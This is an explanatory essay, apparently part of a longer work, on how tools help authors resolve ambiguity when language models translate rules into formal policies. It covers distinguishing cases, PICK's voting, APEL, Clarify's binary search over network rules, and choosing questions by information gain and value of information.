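The ambiguity-reduction workflow that AWS announced in June 2026 rewrites variable descriptions and the lists of values each variable can take. The author can review the result but does not have to choose between two readings. According to AWS, an author using the web console selects "Resolve ambiguities", reviews the proposed changes and selects "Accept changes". A customer using the programming interface retrieves the revised policy with one command and updates the draft with another. AWS tells customers to review the changes in between, but a script could run both steps without anyone reading the changes.

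Reviewing an edited description is harder than answering a question about it. To catch the change to tenureMonths, the author would have to notice the word "continuously" in a long definition and think of an employee who left and returned. A tool could instead ask the author directly whether earlier periods of employment count.

AWS announced another workflow at the same time, for customers who have written tests for their policy. It finds the changes the policy needs to pass those tests. Here the author has specified the right results, but only for the situations in the tests. If no test includes a returning employee, the revised policy could treat that person either way and still pass.

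### Formulas, paraphrases and missing options

Stating the readings lets the author see the general difference between them at once. "The recipient must always be a relative" describes both rows of the table in which the sharing rule's readings disagree. If the author is instead asked about giving Dana's number to her colleague and says no, the reason might be specific to colleagues or phone numbers.

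The author has to understand the options, but many authors don't read formulas, and even someone who knows logic could mistake **(consent OR emergency) AND (consent OR relative)** for the relatives-only reading. Allen designed his notation as a compromise between logic and prose, and he and Saxon showed each option as full text, as abbreviated text and as a diagram with arrows.

Plain words avoid this problem but require another translation, this time from logic into English. A solver can prove that two formulas differ, but it can't guarantee that their paraphrases do. A model might offer these two options for the sharing rule:

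- The assistant may share details with the user's consent, or in an emergency with a relative.
- The assistant may share details with the user's consent or in an emergency, with a relative.

Two readings can both be defensible paraphrases of a rule but differ only in the position of a comma. A paraphrase can also repeat the original ambiguity. Allen and Engholm give the example "Persons who are doctors and lawyers qualify", which could admit members of either profession or only people who belong to both. Changing it to "doctors as well as lawyers" would leave the same doubt. When the wording is unclear, showing a scenario next to each reading, as the Bedrock findings do, gives the author another way to see the difference.

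A two-option question can also leave out the reading the author intended. Suppose the author meant that minors may register but need not. A tool that offers only "the rule says nothing about minors" and "minors must not register" gives this author no correct answer. If the author picks the closer option, the tool records it as what the author meant.

The risk is greater when two readings differ in more than one respect. Imagine these options for the registration rule:

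- Adults must register, and minors need not.
- Adults may choose whether to register, and minors must not.

A drafter who wants to require adults to register and bar minors from registering can't accept either option. Asking about "shall" and "unless" separately, as Allen and Saxon did, avoids the problem. A tool that compares the two largest groups of formulas is comparing complete readings of the sentence, so it can easily combine several differences in one question.

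Letting authors type their own answer helps those who notice that their reading is missing. But an author who sees two plausible options may not look for a third. Allen and Saxon's "something else" option at least reminds the author that the list may be incomplete.

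## Asking the author to judge concrete cases

A tool can describe a situation in which two readings of a rule would lead to different outcomes and ask the author what should happen. The author can answer yes or no, without having to read formulas or compare paraphrases. The question about giving Dana's phone number to her colleague works this way.

An author could also write test cases without help, but someone with only one reading in mind has no particular reason to test situations where another reading would give a different result.

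### Computing a distinguishing case

To find a situation that the consent-suffices reading permits and the relatives-only reading forbids, the tool joins the first formula to the negation of the second:

**[consent OR (emergency AND relative)] AND NOT [(consent OR emergency) AND relative]**

The first bracket can be true in two ways. One is an emergency with a relative, but then the relatives-only formula is true as well, so its negation fails. The other is consent. In that case "consent OR emergency" is true, and the negation holds only if the recipient is not a relative. The whole condition therefore reduces to

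**consent AND NOT relative**

"Emergency" has dropped out, which is why two rows of the original table qualify.

The reverse search finds no case, because the consent-suffices reading permits everything the relatives-only reading does. If the first search had also found none, the two readings would have been equivalent and there would have been nothing to ask the author.

Two readings of a numerical rule can differ in very few cases. If one reading of a leave policy requires more than 12 months of service and another requires at least 12, and the policy counts whole months, the readings differ only for an employee with exactly 12 months.

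The solver returns only a list of values, which the tool must turn into a question. A template with one fixed sentence per variable preserves the facts but sounds stilted. A language model writes more naturally but can change the facts. If it described the recipient as "Dana's cousin, who works with her", both readings would permit sharing, and the author's answer would not help to choose between them. One safeguard is to translate the finished question back into values and check that the readings still give different results.

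### Change-impact analysis

Researchers in access control were computing such differences long before language models could write formulas. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) begins with a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the access policy and the information disappears from the page, but the company doesn't know what else the edit changed.

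Their tool, Margrave, compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests that they decide differently. In one example, a university lets faculty view and assign two kinds of grades, internal and external. It then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades because faculty must take final responsibility for external ones. A careless edit gives the assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight requests that the old policy didn't permit and the new one does:

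| Request by a teaching assistant | Not also a student | Also a student | Should the policy permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View internal grades | newly permitted | newly permitted | yes |
| Assign internal grades | newly permitted | newly permitted | yes |
| View external grades | newly permitted | newly permitted | no |
| Assign external grades | newly permitted | newly permitted | no |

Fisler and colleagues expect an attentive reader of the list to notice four changes involving external grades and realise that something is wrong. Nobody had to state in advance that teaching assistants must not touch external grades. After the correction, the list contains only internal grades.

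Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram instead of using a solver of the kind described above. A decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no tests that stores identical branches only once. Margrave then merges the two diagrams so that every endpoint holds a pair of decisions, one from each policy. Fisler and colleagues report that computing the difference took two milliseconds for a working conference-management system with 50 yes-or-no variables, which have more than a quadrillion combinations.

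Margrave printed its results as rows of zeros and ones, which Fisler and colleagues admitted were not ready for end users. One principle listed in the slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* is that "you shouldn't have to be a logician to use formal methods". In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) used the comparison for another purpose, generating test requests for policies.

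Change-impact analysis lists the differences between an old policy and a new one, and leaves the maintainer to study them. Choosing among several candidate readings means keeping track of more comparisons. Four candidates make six pairs, and a verdict on one request can count for or against each of the four.

### PICK's procedure

PICK, short for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout, does this bookkeeping. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built it for three kinds of formal language: access-control policies, regular expressions (patterns that decide which strings of text count as, say, a date) and a logic for describing sequences of events. Fisler and Krishnamurthi worked on this tool too. It runs as a loop:

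1. The author describes the rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model produces several candidate formalizations, by default about four. They can also come from different models, or from deliberate alterations that reproduce mistakes people are known to make.
3. PICK groups equivalent candidates, so that it never asks about a difference in form alone. It keeps every version, because the author may later prefer the shorter or clearer one.
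4. PICK computes two cases and shows them side by side.
5. The author accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure".
6. PICK applies each answer to all the candidates, eliminates those with too many votes against them, and returns to step 4 if several are left.

In step 4, PICK chooses cases based on how the candidates overlap. If one permits everything the other does and more, PICK can show one case that both permit and one that only the looser candidate permits. For the sharing rule, these could be Dana's brother and Dana's colleague, both with her consent. If each candidate permits something the other forbids, PICK shows one case that only the first permits and one that only the second permits. With more than two candidates, it looks for cases that some permit and others forbid. It searches for about one second, since Prasad and colleagues would rather show a fairly good case promptly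 than keep the author waiting for the best one.

The votes are not symmetrical:

| Author's answer | Candidates that permit the case | Candidates that forbid the case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | one upvote | one downvote |
| Reject | one downvote | no vote |
| Unsure | no vote | no vote |

A candidate policy gets no credit for forbidding a case the author rejects. Otherwise, a policy that forbade everything could win just because the author had rejected many cases. A candidate needs at least one upvote to be selected, which means the author has accepted something it permits.

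Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. In early trials one was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate, so Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to make the procedure more tolerant of mistakes. As a result, the winning candidate can disagree with one of the author's answers. Some candidates differ in only one case, like the two readings of 12 months' service. That case alone can't give either candidate two downvotes, so PICK lowers the threshold for them.

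The loop stops when one candidate with enough support remains, or when no candidates remain. Prasad and colleagues regard an empty result as useful and give three possible explanations for it. The author may have misjudged a case, the model may never have produced the right candidate, or the author's wishes may be inconsistent. PICK keeps all the earlier answers on screen so the author can correct mistakes, and changing an answer can bring back an eliminated candidate. If the model didn't produce the right candidate, the author can revise the description. PICK then sends the earlier answers to the model with the new description and applies them to the new candidates.

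### A gradebook worked through

One of the access-control policies that Prasad and colleagues used governs who may view and grade assignments. They made the wrong candidates by altering the correct policy so that one permitted more requests, one permitted fewer, and one permitted some different ones. The rules below are simpler than theirs but follow the same pattern.

Suppose the description is "Faculty and teaching assistants may view and grade submitted assignments. Students may not." This leaves open what happens to a teaching assistant who is also a student. There are four candidates:

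| Candidate | Faculty may view and grade | Teaching assistants may view and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Base | submitted work | submitted work |
| Stricter | submitted work | submitted work, unless they are also students |
| Looser | any work | any work |
| Mixed | any work | submitted work, unless they are also students |

Suppose also that the author wants the base policy. Two rounds of two cases are then enough. The last four columns give each candidate's upvotes and downvotes so far:

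| Case | Answer | Base | Stricter | Looser | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teaching assistant who is also a student wants to grade submitted work | accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down |
| A faculty member wants to grade unsubmitted work | reject | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | **out** |
| A teaching assistant who is also a student wants to view submitted work | accept | 2 up, 0 down | **out** | 2 up, 1 down | out |
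| A teaching assistant who is not a student wants to view unsubmitted work | reject | 2 up, 0 down | out | **out** | out |

The base policy is selected without the author having read any of the four. In PICK's user studies, people who judged cases generally chose correctly more often than people who only read the candidates.

The first and third cases in the example differ only in whether the teaching assistant wants to grade the work or view it, but PICK treats them as two votes on the same disagreement. An author could reasonably let student assistants view submitted work but not grade it. If the other two answers stayed the same, PICK would still eliminate the looser and mixed policies, but the base and stricter policies would each have one downvote. Further cases could not separate these two because they disagree about no other requests. None of the four candidates expresses what this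 author wants, but the result would be a tie rather than the empty list that signals a problem.

Real policies can involve hundreds of roles, but each case stays the same size because a request still consists of a person, an action and a resource. Although the number of people and files is unlimited in principle, most of them are interchangeable under the policy. A tool can therefore search a limited number and still find the differences that matter, an assumption that Prasad and colleagues describe as standard and effective.

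### What the formal language must allow

This method works only with formal languages that can negate a formula and combine two formulas with AND, because the tool has to be able to express "A permits this and B doesn't" for two candidates A and B. The tool must also be able to check whether two formulas are equivalent, check whether a formula permits a given case, and generate cases that satisfy a formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe the software that accompanies the PICK paper in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)*. To add a language, a developer has to supply operations that test whether a candidate permits a case, test whether two candidates are equivalent, and generate a distinguishing case, but doesn't have to change the voting code.

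Formulas with yes-or-no variables, like those for the sharing rule, meet all these conditions. The database language SQL doesn't, since no program can decide for every pair of queries whether one always returns everything the other returns. Tools can get around this by comparing queries on one particular database. Prasad and colleagues see a more basic obstacle, which is that the author has to judge a case easily, but a query makes sense only together with its data. To decide whether an average over a thousand rows is correct, a person would have to redo the calculation. A rule about expense claims could have the same problem if each case included a year of receipts.

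### Realistic cases and merely possible ones

A solver can return any case that satisfies its conditions, and that case may be of little use to a person. Prasad and colleagues give the example of the date 10-10-2012, which may separate two patterns but doesn't show the author whether the day or the month comes first. The order is obvious in 22-04-2012, although this date might rule out fewer candidates. PICK therefore has the language model suggest some cases of its own and lets the author edit the ones on screen.

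Margrave's constraints, such as "no faculty member is also a student", exclude impossible cases in the same way as background assertions, but it's easy to exclude too much. When the university in the grading example lets relatives of faculty take courses and receive grades, some of the newly permitted requests come from faculty members. This can happen because two professors can be married to each other, though it could look like an error in the analysis. The new policy would therefore let one person both assign and receive external grades, which the university wanted to prevent.

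Margrave also found a request in which a student received a grade and assigned one at the same time. That sounds like nonsense too, but the policy language allows a request to contain several actions, so a forbidden action could be allowed along with a permitted one. An author who saw this case without an explanation would probably dismiss it. It is reasonable to show an ordinary case if one distinguishes the readings, and otherwise to show an unusual case and explain how it could happen.

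### Small differences and stray details

PICK shows cases in pairs because psychology research suggests that people notice a feature more easily when they see two similar examples side by side. An optional display highlights the differences. PICK doesn't guarantee that the two cases differ in only one relevant feature, which matters when someone tries to infer the reason for an answer.

For the sharing rule, a good pair would be:

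- Dana has agreed that the assistant may give her phone number to her brother. There is no emergency.
- Dana has agreed that the assistant may give her phone number to a colleague, who is not a relative. There is no emergency.

If the author accepts the first case and rejects the second, kinship is the likely reason. If the second case were about Dana's medical records, the author might reject it because the records are sensitive. The tool would still record a vote against the reading that consent is enough, because its formula has no variable for the kind of information.

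Every concrete case contains details that the formula leaves out. The sharing rule covers "details", but a question has to be about something specific, such as a phone number or an address. The recipient might be a colleague, a landlord or a former husband, and an author could well react differently to each. A second case helps detect such a reaction only if its incidental details are different. If two questions are both about medical records, the author could downvote both for the same irrelevant reason.

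A variable that doesn't affect the disagreement can also sway the author. The two readings disagree about Dana's colleague whether or not there is an emergency, but an author who pictures Dana unconscious in an ambulance may say yes out of concern for her. The version without an emergency is a better test of whether consent is enough. Margrave's output has a "don't care" symbol for variables whose value makes no difference. A tool could use this to pick the least distracting value, or leave the detail out if the question makes sense without it.

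### Replies other than yes and no

PICK's "unsure" option lets the author skip a case and come back to it later. It has no effect on the votes, which is sensible if the author simply needs more time. But an author may have other reasons for not answering yes or no, and some of them reveal a problem with the rule or the question. A tool could offer them as separate replies:

| Reply | Possible meaning | What the tool could do |
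|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | The author hasn't decided | Leave the votes alone and return to the case |
| "This rule shouldn't decide it" | The rule is meant to be silent here | Look for a reading that leaves the case open |
| "It depends" | A relevant fact is missing | Ask which fact, and add a variable for it |
| "This can't happen" | The solver lacks some background knowledge | Add the fact as a constraint, after checking it |

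The formal language has to support the second reply. In a yes-or-no formula, everything that a rule doesn't permit counts as forbidden, so the formula can't represent a case that the rule doesn't cover. Margrave has a separate decision, "not applicable", for requests that no rule covers, and it reports a change to "permit" differently depending on whether the earlier decision was "not applicable" or "deny". An author who meant "unless" in the weak sense needs this distinction, because neither yes nor no correctly answers the question about Dana's colleague. If the user has consented, the relatives-only reading forbids sharing with him, and the consent-suffices reading leaves the matter to some other rule.

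"It depends" may be the most informative of these replies. If an author says the answer depends on what Dana's colleague wants the number for, they have named a condition that neither reading contains. PICK can't record that condition if the only choices are accept, reject and unsure, so the author would have to realise that the description needs revising.

### What one answer leaves open

When the author says yes to Dana's colleague, that settles the case and rules out the relatives-only reading, but it is no evidence about situations where the two readings give the same result.

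Suppose Dana has told the assistant never to give her brother any information about her, and then there is an emergency. Under both readings, the assistant may give him information, because he is a relative and there is an emergency. The rule's author might be horrified, but comparing the two readings won't produce this case, because the outcome is the same under both.

Prasad and colleagues point out that PICK could keep going after only one candidate is left, by showing more cases which that candidate permits or forbids. The author could then reject something that all the candidates got wrong. But the solver can only build cases from the variables it has. For example, "consent false" covers both a user whom nobody has asked and a user who has refused. If the tool asked about a case with a relative, an emergency and no consent, the author would probably picture someone too ill to be asked.

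## Choosing which question to ask next

When a rule has more than two readings, the tool has to decide which difference to ask about first.

The sharing rule has four readings once the word "consented" comes into doubt. On a narrow reading, the user must have consented to this particular disclosure. On a wide reading, consent to sharing in general is also enough, such as a ticked box in the account settings. Either meaning can go with either grouping. Suppose that ten translations split 4–3–2–1 among the four combinations, and that the tool uses these shares as probabilities:

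| | Narrow consent | Wide consent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent-suffices reading | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Relatives-only reading | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The case of Dana's colleague can serve as the grouping question. She agreed to that particular disclosure, so her consent counts on both the narrow and the wide reading. A consent question could be:

> Dana once ticked a box that lets the assistant share her details. Her brother wants her phone number, and nobody has asked her about it. There is no emergency. May the assistant give him the number?

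The consent question has to be about a relative, because both groupings permit sharing the number with a brother if Dana has consented. The answer then depends only on what counts as consent. If the question were about a colleague, only one of the four readings would permit sharing, so an answer of "no" would leave the other three possible.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the intended reading that a question's answer would bring. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy formula from semantic entropy, applied here to the probabilities of the readings. For a yes-or-no question:

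**gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]**

The four readings start with an entropy of 1.85 bits. The author answers yes to the grouping question with probability 0.7, which leaves narrow and wide consent at odds of 4 to 3 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. A no leaves them at odds of 2 to 1 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The remaining entropy, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.97 bits, so asking the question reduces the entropy by an average of 1.85 − 0.97 = 0.88 bits.

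The answer to the consent question is yes with probability 0.4, which would leave the two groupings at odds of 3 to 1, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A no would leave them at 2 to 1, or 0.92 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the expected gain is 0.97 bits, so the tool should ask about consent first.

There is a shortcut when every reading gives a definite answer to the question. The gain then equals the entropy of the answer itself, which depends only on how evenly the question divides the probability:

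| Probability of the two answers | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 |
| 60–40 | 0.97 |
| 70–30 | 0.88 |
| 80–20 | 0.72 |
| 90–10 | 0.47 |

An author who answers both questions correctly will identify the reading in either order, but the order matters if the author stops after one. The tool's best guess would be right 70% of the time after the consent question and 60% after the grouping question, compared with 40% after neither. A tool that compares only the two largest groups of translations would also ask about consent here, but it would never ask about the grouping, because those two groups don't differ on it.

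Splitting the list of possible readings evenly saves more questions when the list is long. Four questions that each halve the list can identify one of 16 equally likely readings, while testing one reading at a time could take up to 15 questions.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Authors sometimes misread a case or click the wrong button. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. The author then says yes to the grouping question with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That answer has an entropy of 0.925 bits, but 0.469 bits of that come from random mistakes and give no information about the rule. The gain is therefore 0.925 − 0.469 = 0.46 bits. For the consent question, it is 0.981 − 0.469 = 0.51 bits. The mistakes remove almost half the gain from each question, but the consent question still has the higher gain.

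A tool that expects mistakes shouldn't delete a reading because of one answer. It can use Bayes' rule instead, multiplying the probability of each reading by the chance that an author who meant it would give that answer, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the author says no to the consent question and yes to the grouping question, the probabilities change like this:

| Reading | At the start | After no to consent | After yes to grouping |
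|---|---|---|---|
| Consent-suffices, narrow | 40% | 62% | 88% |
| Consent-suffices, wide | 30% | 5% | 7% |
| Relatives-only, narrow | 20% | 31% | 5% |
| Relatives-only, wide | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

With perfect answers, the tool would now be certain. With 10% errors, it still has a 12% chance of being wrong.

### Informative cases that people can read

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used this calculation in APEL, a system that helps people who can't program choose between database queries. For each request in English, Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote 4,000 queries. The researchers grouped the queries that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 largest groups. The size of each group determined its starting probability.

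APEL shows a person a small database and up to six possible results, and the person picks the right one. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners and returned the names on both lists. The mistake shows up in a database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, because the query returns "Alice" even though neither student owns both.

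To find such a database, APEL generates many large ones at random and keeps the one with the highest expected gain. It then removes records a few at a time, trying to preserve the gain, and searches for the best version with at most 30 records. Shrinking the database makes each question somewhat less informative. In a simulation with perfect answers, one question about a small database led to the right query for 81% of requests, compared with 86% for one question about the full sample database. But the sample databases had 33,295 records on average, which nobody could check by hand. With up to three questions about small databases, accuracy rose to 91%.

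Zhong and colleagues also tested APEL on 11 university students with no experience of the query language. Two or three students worked on each of 240 requests, and each student answered an average of 1.84 questions per request. They picked the right result only 72% of the time, close to the 70% that APEL assumed when it chose the questions. Combining their answers still gave the right query for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's most frequent query. The improvement was largest for requests rated hard, from 43% to 73%. The original labels, written by database experts, were also right 75% of the time.

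This is good evidence that reweighting can turn fairly unreliable answers into a better choice. It is weaker evidence about authors, because the students were interpreting other people's requests. For example, one request was to "count the number of friends Kyle has", but the database could contain two students named Kyle. Some students spent a long time guessing what such requests meant, whereas an author could have decided. The standard for a correct query may also have favored APEL, because two of the researchers used APEL to set that standard, correcting 61 of the experts' 240 labels. The dataset's corresponding author endorsed those corrections.

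### Estimating the gain from samples

A language model can also propose its own questions and pick the best one by judgement. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) compares this with estimating each question's gain. In the paper's method, a model generates a set of possible solutions and five possible questions. The method then works out the answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

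They tried it on programming tasks, where a question was a test of what the program should do. A yes-or-no question gave an input and an output and asked whether they matched, and an open question gave only the input and asked for the right output. After four questions, the model wrote new programs. The table shows the percentage that passed hidden tests, for two of the models:

| Task set and model | Yes-or-no, chosen by the model | Yes-or-no, chosen by gain | Open, chosen by the model | Open, chosen by gain |
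|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Choosing questions by gain helped in every row, though sometimes by very little. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks for more capable models. It did on HumanEval, but on the harder tasks GPT-4o-mini benefited more than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are now old, and a current one may well choose good questions unaided on easy tasks.

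The answers came from running a correct program, which simulates an author who never makes a mistake or gets tired. This matters especially for the open questions, which can provide more than one bit because they have more than two possible answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues expect that a person would find these questions harder to answer. Similarly, a correct answer to a question that lists all four readings of the sharing rule would provide the full 1.85 bits at once, but the author would have to compare four paraphrases.

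*CLAIM* (2026) uses a related method for general questions to a chatbot. For each possible clarifying question, it simulates the user's reply and has several language models answer the original question again. It then picks the clarifying question that most reduces the spread of their answers.

### Binary search over network rules

In computer networks, it is often unclear where a new rule belongs in a list. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* names overlapping rules and conflicting priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity. Suppose an operator adds "allow web traffic to the payroll server" to a list that already contains "block all traffic from the guest network". Web traffic from a guest to the payroll server matches both rules, so the guest gets through only if the new rule is higher in the list.

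Clarify, a prototype that Mondal and colleagues described in July 2025, is designed to find a new rule's position in an ordered list by showing the operator a series of examples. A language model writes the new rule without seeing the rest of the list. Another program collects the existing rules that overlap with it, picks the middle one, and shows the operator an example that matches both that rule and the new one. If the operator wants the new rule to decide the example, the new rule must go above the middle one, and otherwise below it. Either answer eliminates half the positions, and the program continues searching in the other half.

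A hundred overlapping rules leave 101 possible positions. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 positions, while six can distinguish only 64, so the operator would need at most seven questions. This applies the even-split principle, treating every position as equally likely.

Some rule lists contain many overlaps. In a large cloud provider's network, Mondal and colleagues found overlapping rules in 69 of 237 access lists. Of these 69, 48 had more than 20 overlaps, and one had over 100. Among 800 routing policies, which control the routes that routers accept and announce, 140 contained overlaps, but only three had more than 20. On the campus network, 37.7% of access lists had conflicts, but only 18.6% did when the count excluded pairs in which one rule covers a special case of the other, which are common and often deliberate. All these figures are based on pairs of rules already in a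 list. A new rule will usually overlap with only some of the existing ones, so seven questions should rarely be necessary.

The prototype could insert a rule only at the top or the bottom of a list, a choice that one question settles, so it has not shown that binary search works in practice. Mondal and colleagues used it to configure three routers in a small invented network, which took 5, 6 and 6 questions for 4, 5 and 5 routing policies. Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) report the same limit and counts in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, the version for the HotNets workshop that November, and call the work a "toy demonstration".

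The workshop version also warns that inserting several rules one after another can fail even when a correct order exists. Clarify accepts any position that works for the current rule, so an arbitrary choice between two equally good positions can block a later rule.

Binary search also works only if a single position for the new rule can satisfy the operator. Suppose the new rule overlaps with rules A, B and C, in that order. If the operator says the new rule should override B, Clarify puts it above B, and therefore above C, without asking about C. If the operator wanted C to override the new rule, no single position would work, but Clarify would not detect this, and the new rule would wrongly override C.

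### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

A tool can also keep one current best guess and test it against other readings. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this for temporal rules, which govern what may happen in what order. In its example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another.

Their program finds candidates without a language model, by listing every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples labeled so far, as many as 5.1 million. It starts with one of the smallest as its hypothesis, then picks another candidate and looks for a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the other candidate without asking a question. Otherwise, a teacher accepts or rejects the sequence, and the program discards every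 formula that classifies it differently. If the hypothesis is discarded, the other candidate replaces it.

At one point, the program's hypothesis for the robot was that every pickup must have a later delivery. A rival hypothesis also banned a second pickup before that delivery. The program asked the teacher about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". The teacher rejected it, so the program adopted the rival hypothesis.

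Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target rules with a simulated teacher. After ten initial examples, the program needed an average of 6.2 more answers for the 20 targets that allowed any sequence of events. It needed only 2.5 for the other 16, which concerned small simulated worlds, such as a taxi game, where many sequences are impossible. The program found a formula equivalent to the target every time, as long as it compared the hypothesis with all its rivals.

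The order of the questions made little difference. On the 20 unrestricted targets, the program needed an average of 15.7 answers, including the initial ten, when it chose rivals that would split the candidates most evenly, and 16.2 when it started with the smallest formulas. One answer could eliminate thousands of formulas however the program picked the rival, and the ten initial examples had probably removed most of the easy ones. A policy tool with four or five candidates benefits even less from a perfect order, and calculating the gain may mainly help it avoid nearly useless questions.

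### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when one reading is probable enough. APEL stops when a candidate passes 90%, after three questions, or when it can't find a suitable database. In the sharing example with 10% errors, two answers left the narrow consent-suffices reading at 88%, so under its threshold APEL would ask a third question. The larger remaining doubt is about consent, so the tool could ask about general consent again, this time with Dana's mother as the recipient. Another no would raise the leading reading to 94%, and the tool could stop. A yes would lower it to 55%, and the author should probably look at the two cases side by side.

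Stopping early makes the order of questions more important. Roy and Huang tried a rule that stops when none of the three highest-ranked rivals leads to a question. For the unrestricted targets, the program found the right formula in all 100 runs when it ranked rivals by how evenly they split the candidates, but in only 64 when it started with the rivals most similar to the hypothesis. Many of these similar rivals were the same formula in different words, so the program stopped while real alternatives remained further down the list. In the simulated worlds, even the best order succeeded in only 64 of 80 runs. Comparing all the rivals required at most four extra answers on average.

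Random testing is a poor substitute for choosing questions deliberately. Roy and Huang checked the results of the early-stopping runs against randomly generated sequences. In the simulated worlds, up to 300 tests per formula exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas, because the random sequences rarely reached situations where the wrong formula and the target differed.

None of these stopping rules measures the chance that the author's reading is missing from the list. If it is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the tool may assign 95% probability to a wrong reading. In the APEL study, the right query was among the candidates for 88% of requests, so asking more questions could not have raised accuracy above that. Roy and Huang guaranteed that the target was on the list by setting the maximum formula size to one more than the target's, which a tool can't do for an unknown rule.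 When they narrowed the list using a deliberately wrong hint about the rule, the success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%, even when they compared all the remaining rivals. Using a wrong hint only to reorder the rivals did not cause this drop.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The figures of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are how often a model produced each reading, which may differ from the chance that the author meant it. In Acar and Goldweber's study of cloud security rules, the most common reading was wrong more often than right when translations disagreed.

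Kobalczyk and colleagues found a related problem when a model played a guessing game about animals. They estimated the gain from each question in two ways, either treating the sampled animals as equally likely or weighting them by the model's own probabilities. After ten questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with equal weights and 4.1 with its own probabilities, where 10 meant that it ranked the right animal first. It scored 4.9 to 5.1 when it chose questions without any calculation, so using its probabilities was worse than not estimating the gain.

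Equal weights would make the grouping and consent questions tie at 1 bit each, since each divides the four readings two against two. Even if the original probabilities were right, asking about the grouping first would gain only 0.09 bits less than asking about consent first. The ranking is also unstable with so few samples. If two of the four translations with the leading reading had been relatives-only instead, the grouping question would have gained 1.00 bit and the consent question 0.97.

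Wrong probabilities do more harm when a tool uses them to decide which questions to skip or when to stop asking. A reading with a starting probability of 2% is hardly worth a question by this measure, even though it may be what the author meant. Conversely, if three of ten translations contain an obvious mistake, a question that rules them out gains 0.88 bits, but the author will find it absurd.

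### Inconsistent answers

Methods that eliminate readings after a single answer can't recover from a mistake. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a Clarify search with seven questions has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of avoiding one. In Roy and Huang's procedure, any wrong label eliminates the target, and the chance of 16 correct labels at the same error rate is 19%. Their teacher never made a mistake, and they leave noisy answers and human users to future work.

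Bayesian reweighting handles mistaken answers better, as APEL's results with 72% accuracy suggest, and so does PICK's requirement of two downvotes. But the standard calculation treats mistakes as independent. An author who thinks "relative" includes close friends will make the same mistake in every case about a friend, and each repetition will make the tool more confident in the wrong reading.

Some replies don't fit the calculation. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out of their model, though they suggest that a tool could penalize questions likely to produce it. An author may also change their mind halfway through because an earlier case made them think. Their earlier answers were correct when given but no longer describe what the rule should do, so it would be wrong to average them with the new answers as if both reflected the same intention.

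### Mistakes with different costs

Like semantic entropy, information gain takes no account of how much a mistake would matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to this and propose measuring how much an answer would improve the final decision:

**value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice now**

The tool scores each question by subtracting a penalty for bothering the user from the question's value. It asks the question with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero.

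This can reverse the order for the sharing rule. Assume perfect answers again. Without asking, a tool that wants to be right as often as possible adopts the consent-suffices grouping and narrow consent. It has a 30% chance of being wrong about the grouping and a 40% chance of being wrong about consent. The value of each question is the expected cost that it avoids:

| Cost of mistakes | Value of grouping question | Value of consent question | Ask first |
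|---|---|---|---|
| Every mistake costs 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | consent |
| A wrong grouping costs 10, a wrong meaning of consent 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | grouping |
| Wrongly choosing consent-suffices costs 10, any other mistake 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | grouping |

In the last row, the tool has a safer default, the relatives-only grouping, which it should adopt if it can't ask. That grouping is wrong 70% of the time, but the loss is only 1 when it is. The expected loss without asking is therefore at most 0.7, so asking is worth much less than in the row above. If each question places a burden of 0.5 on the author, measured on the same scale, the tool would ask nothing in the first row. In the other two, it would ask about the grouping and then stop.

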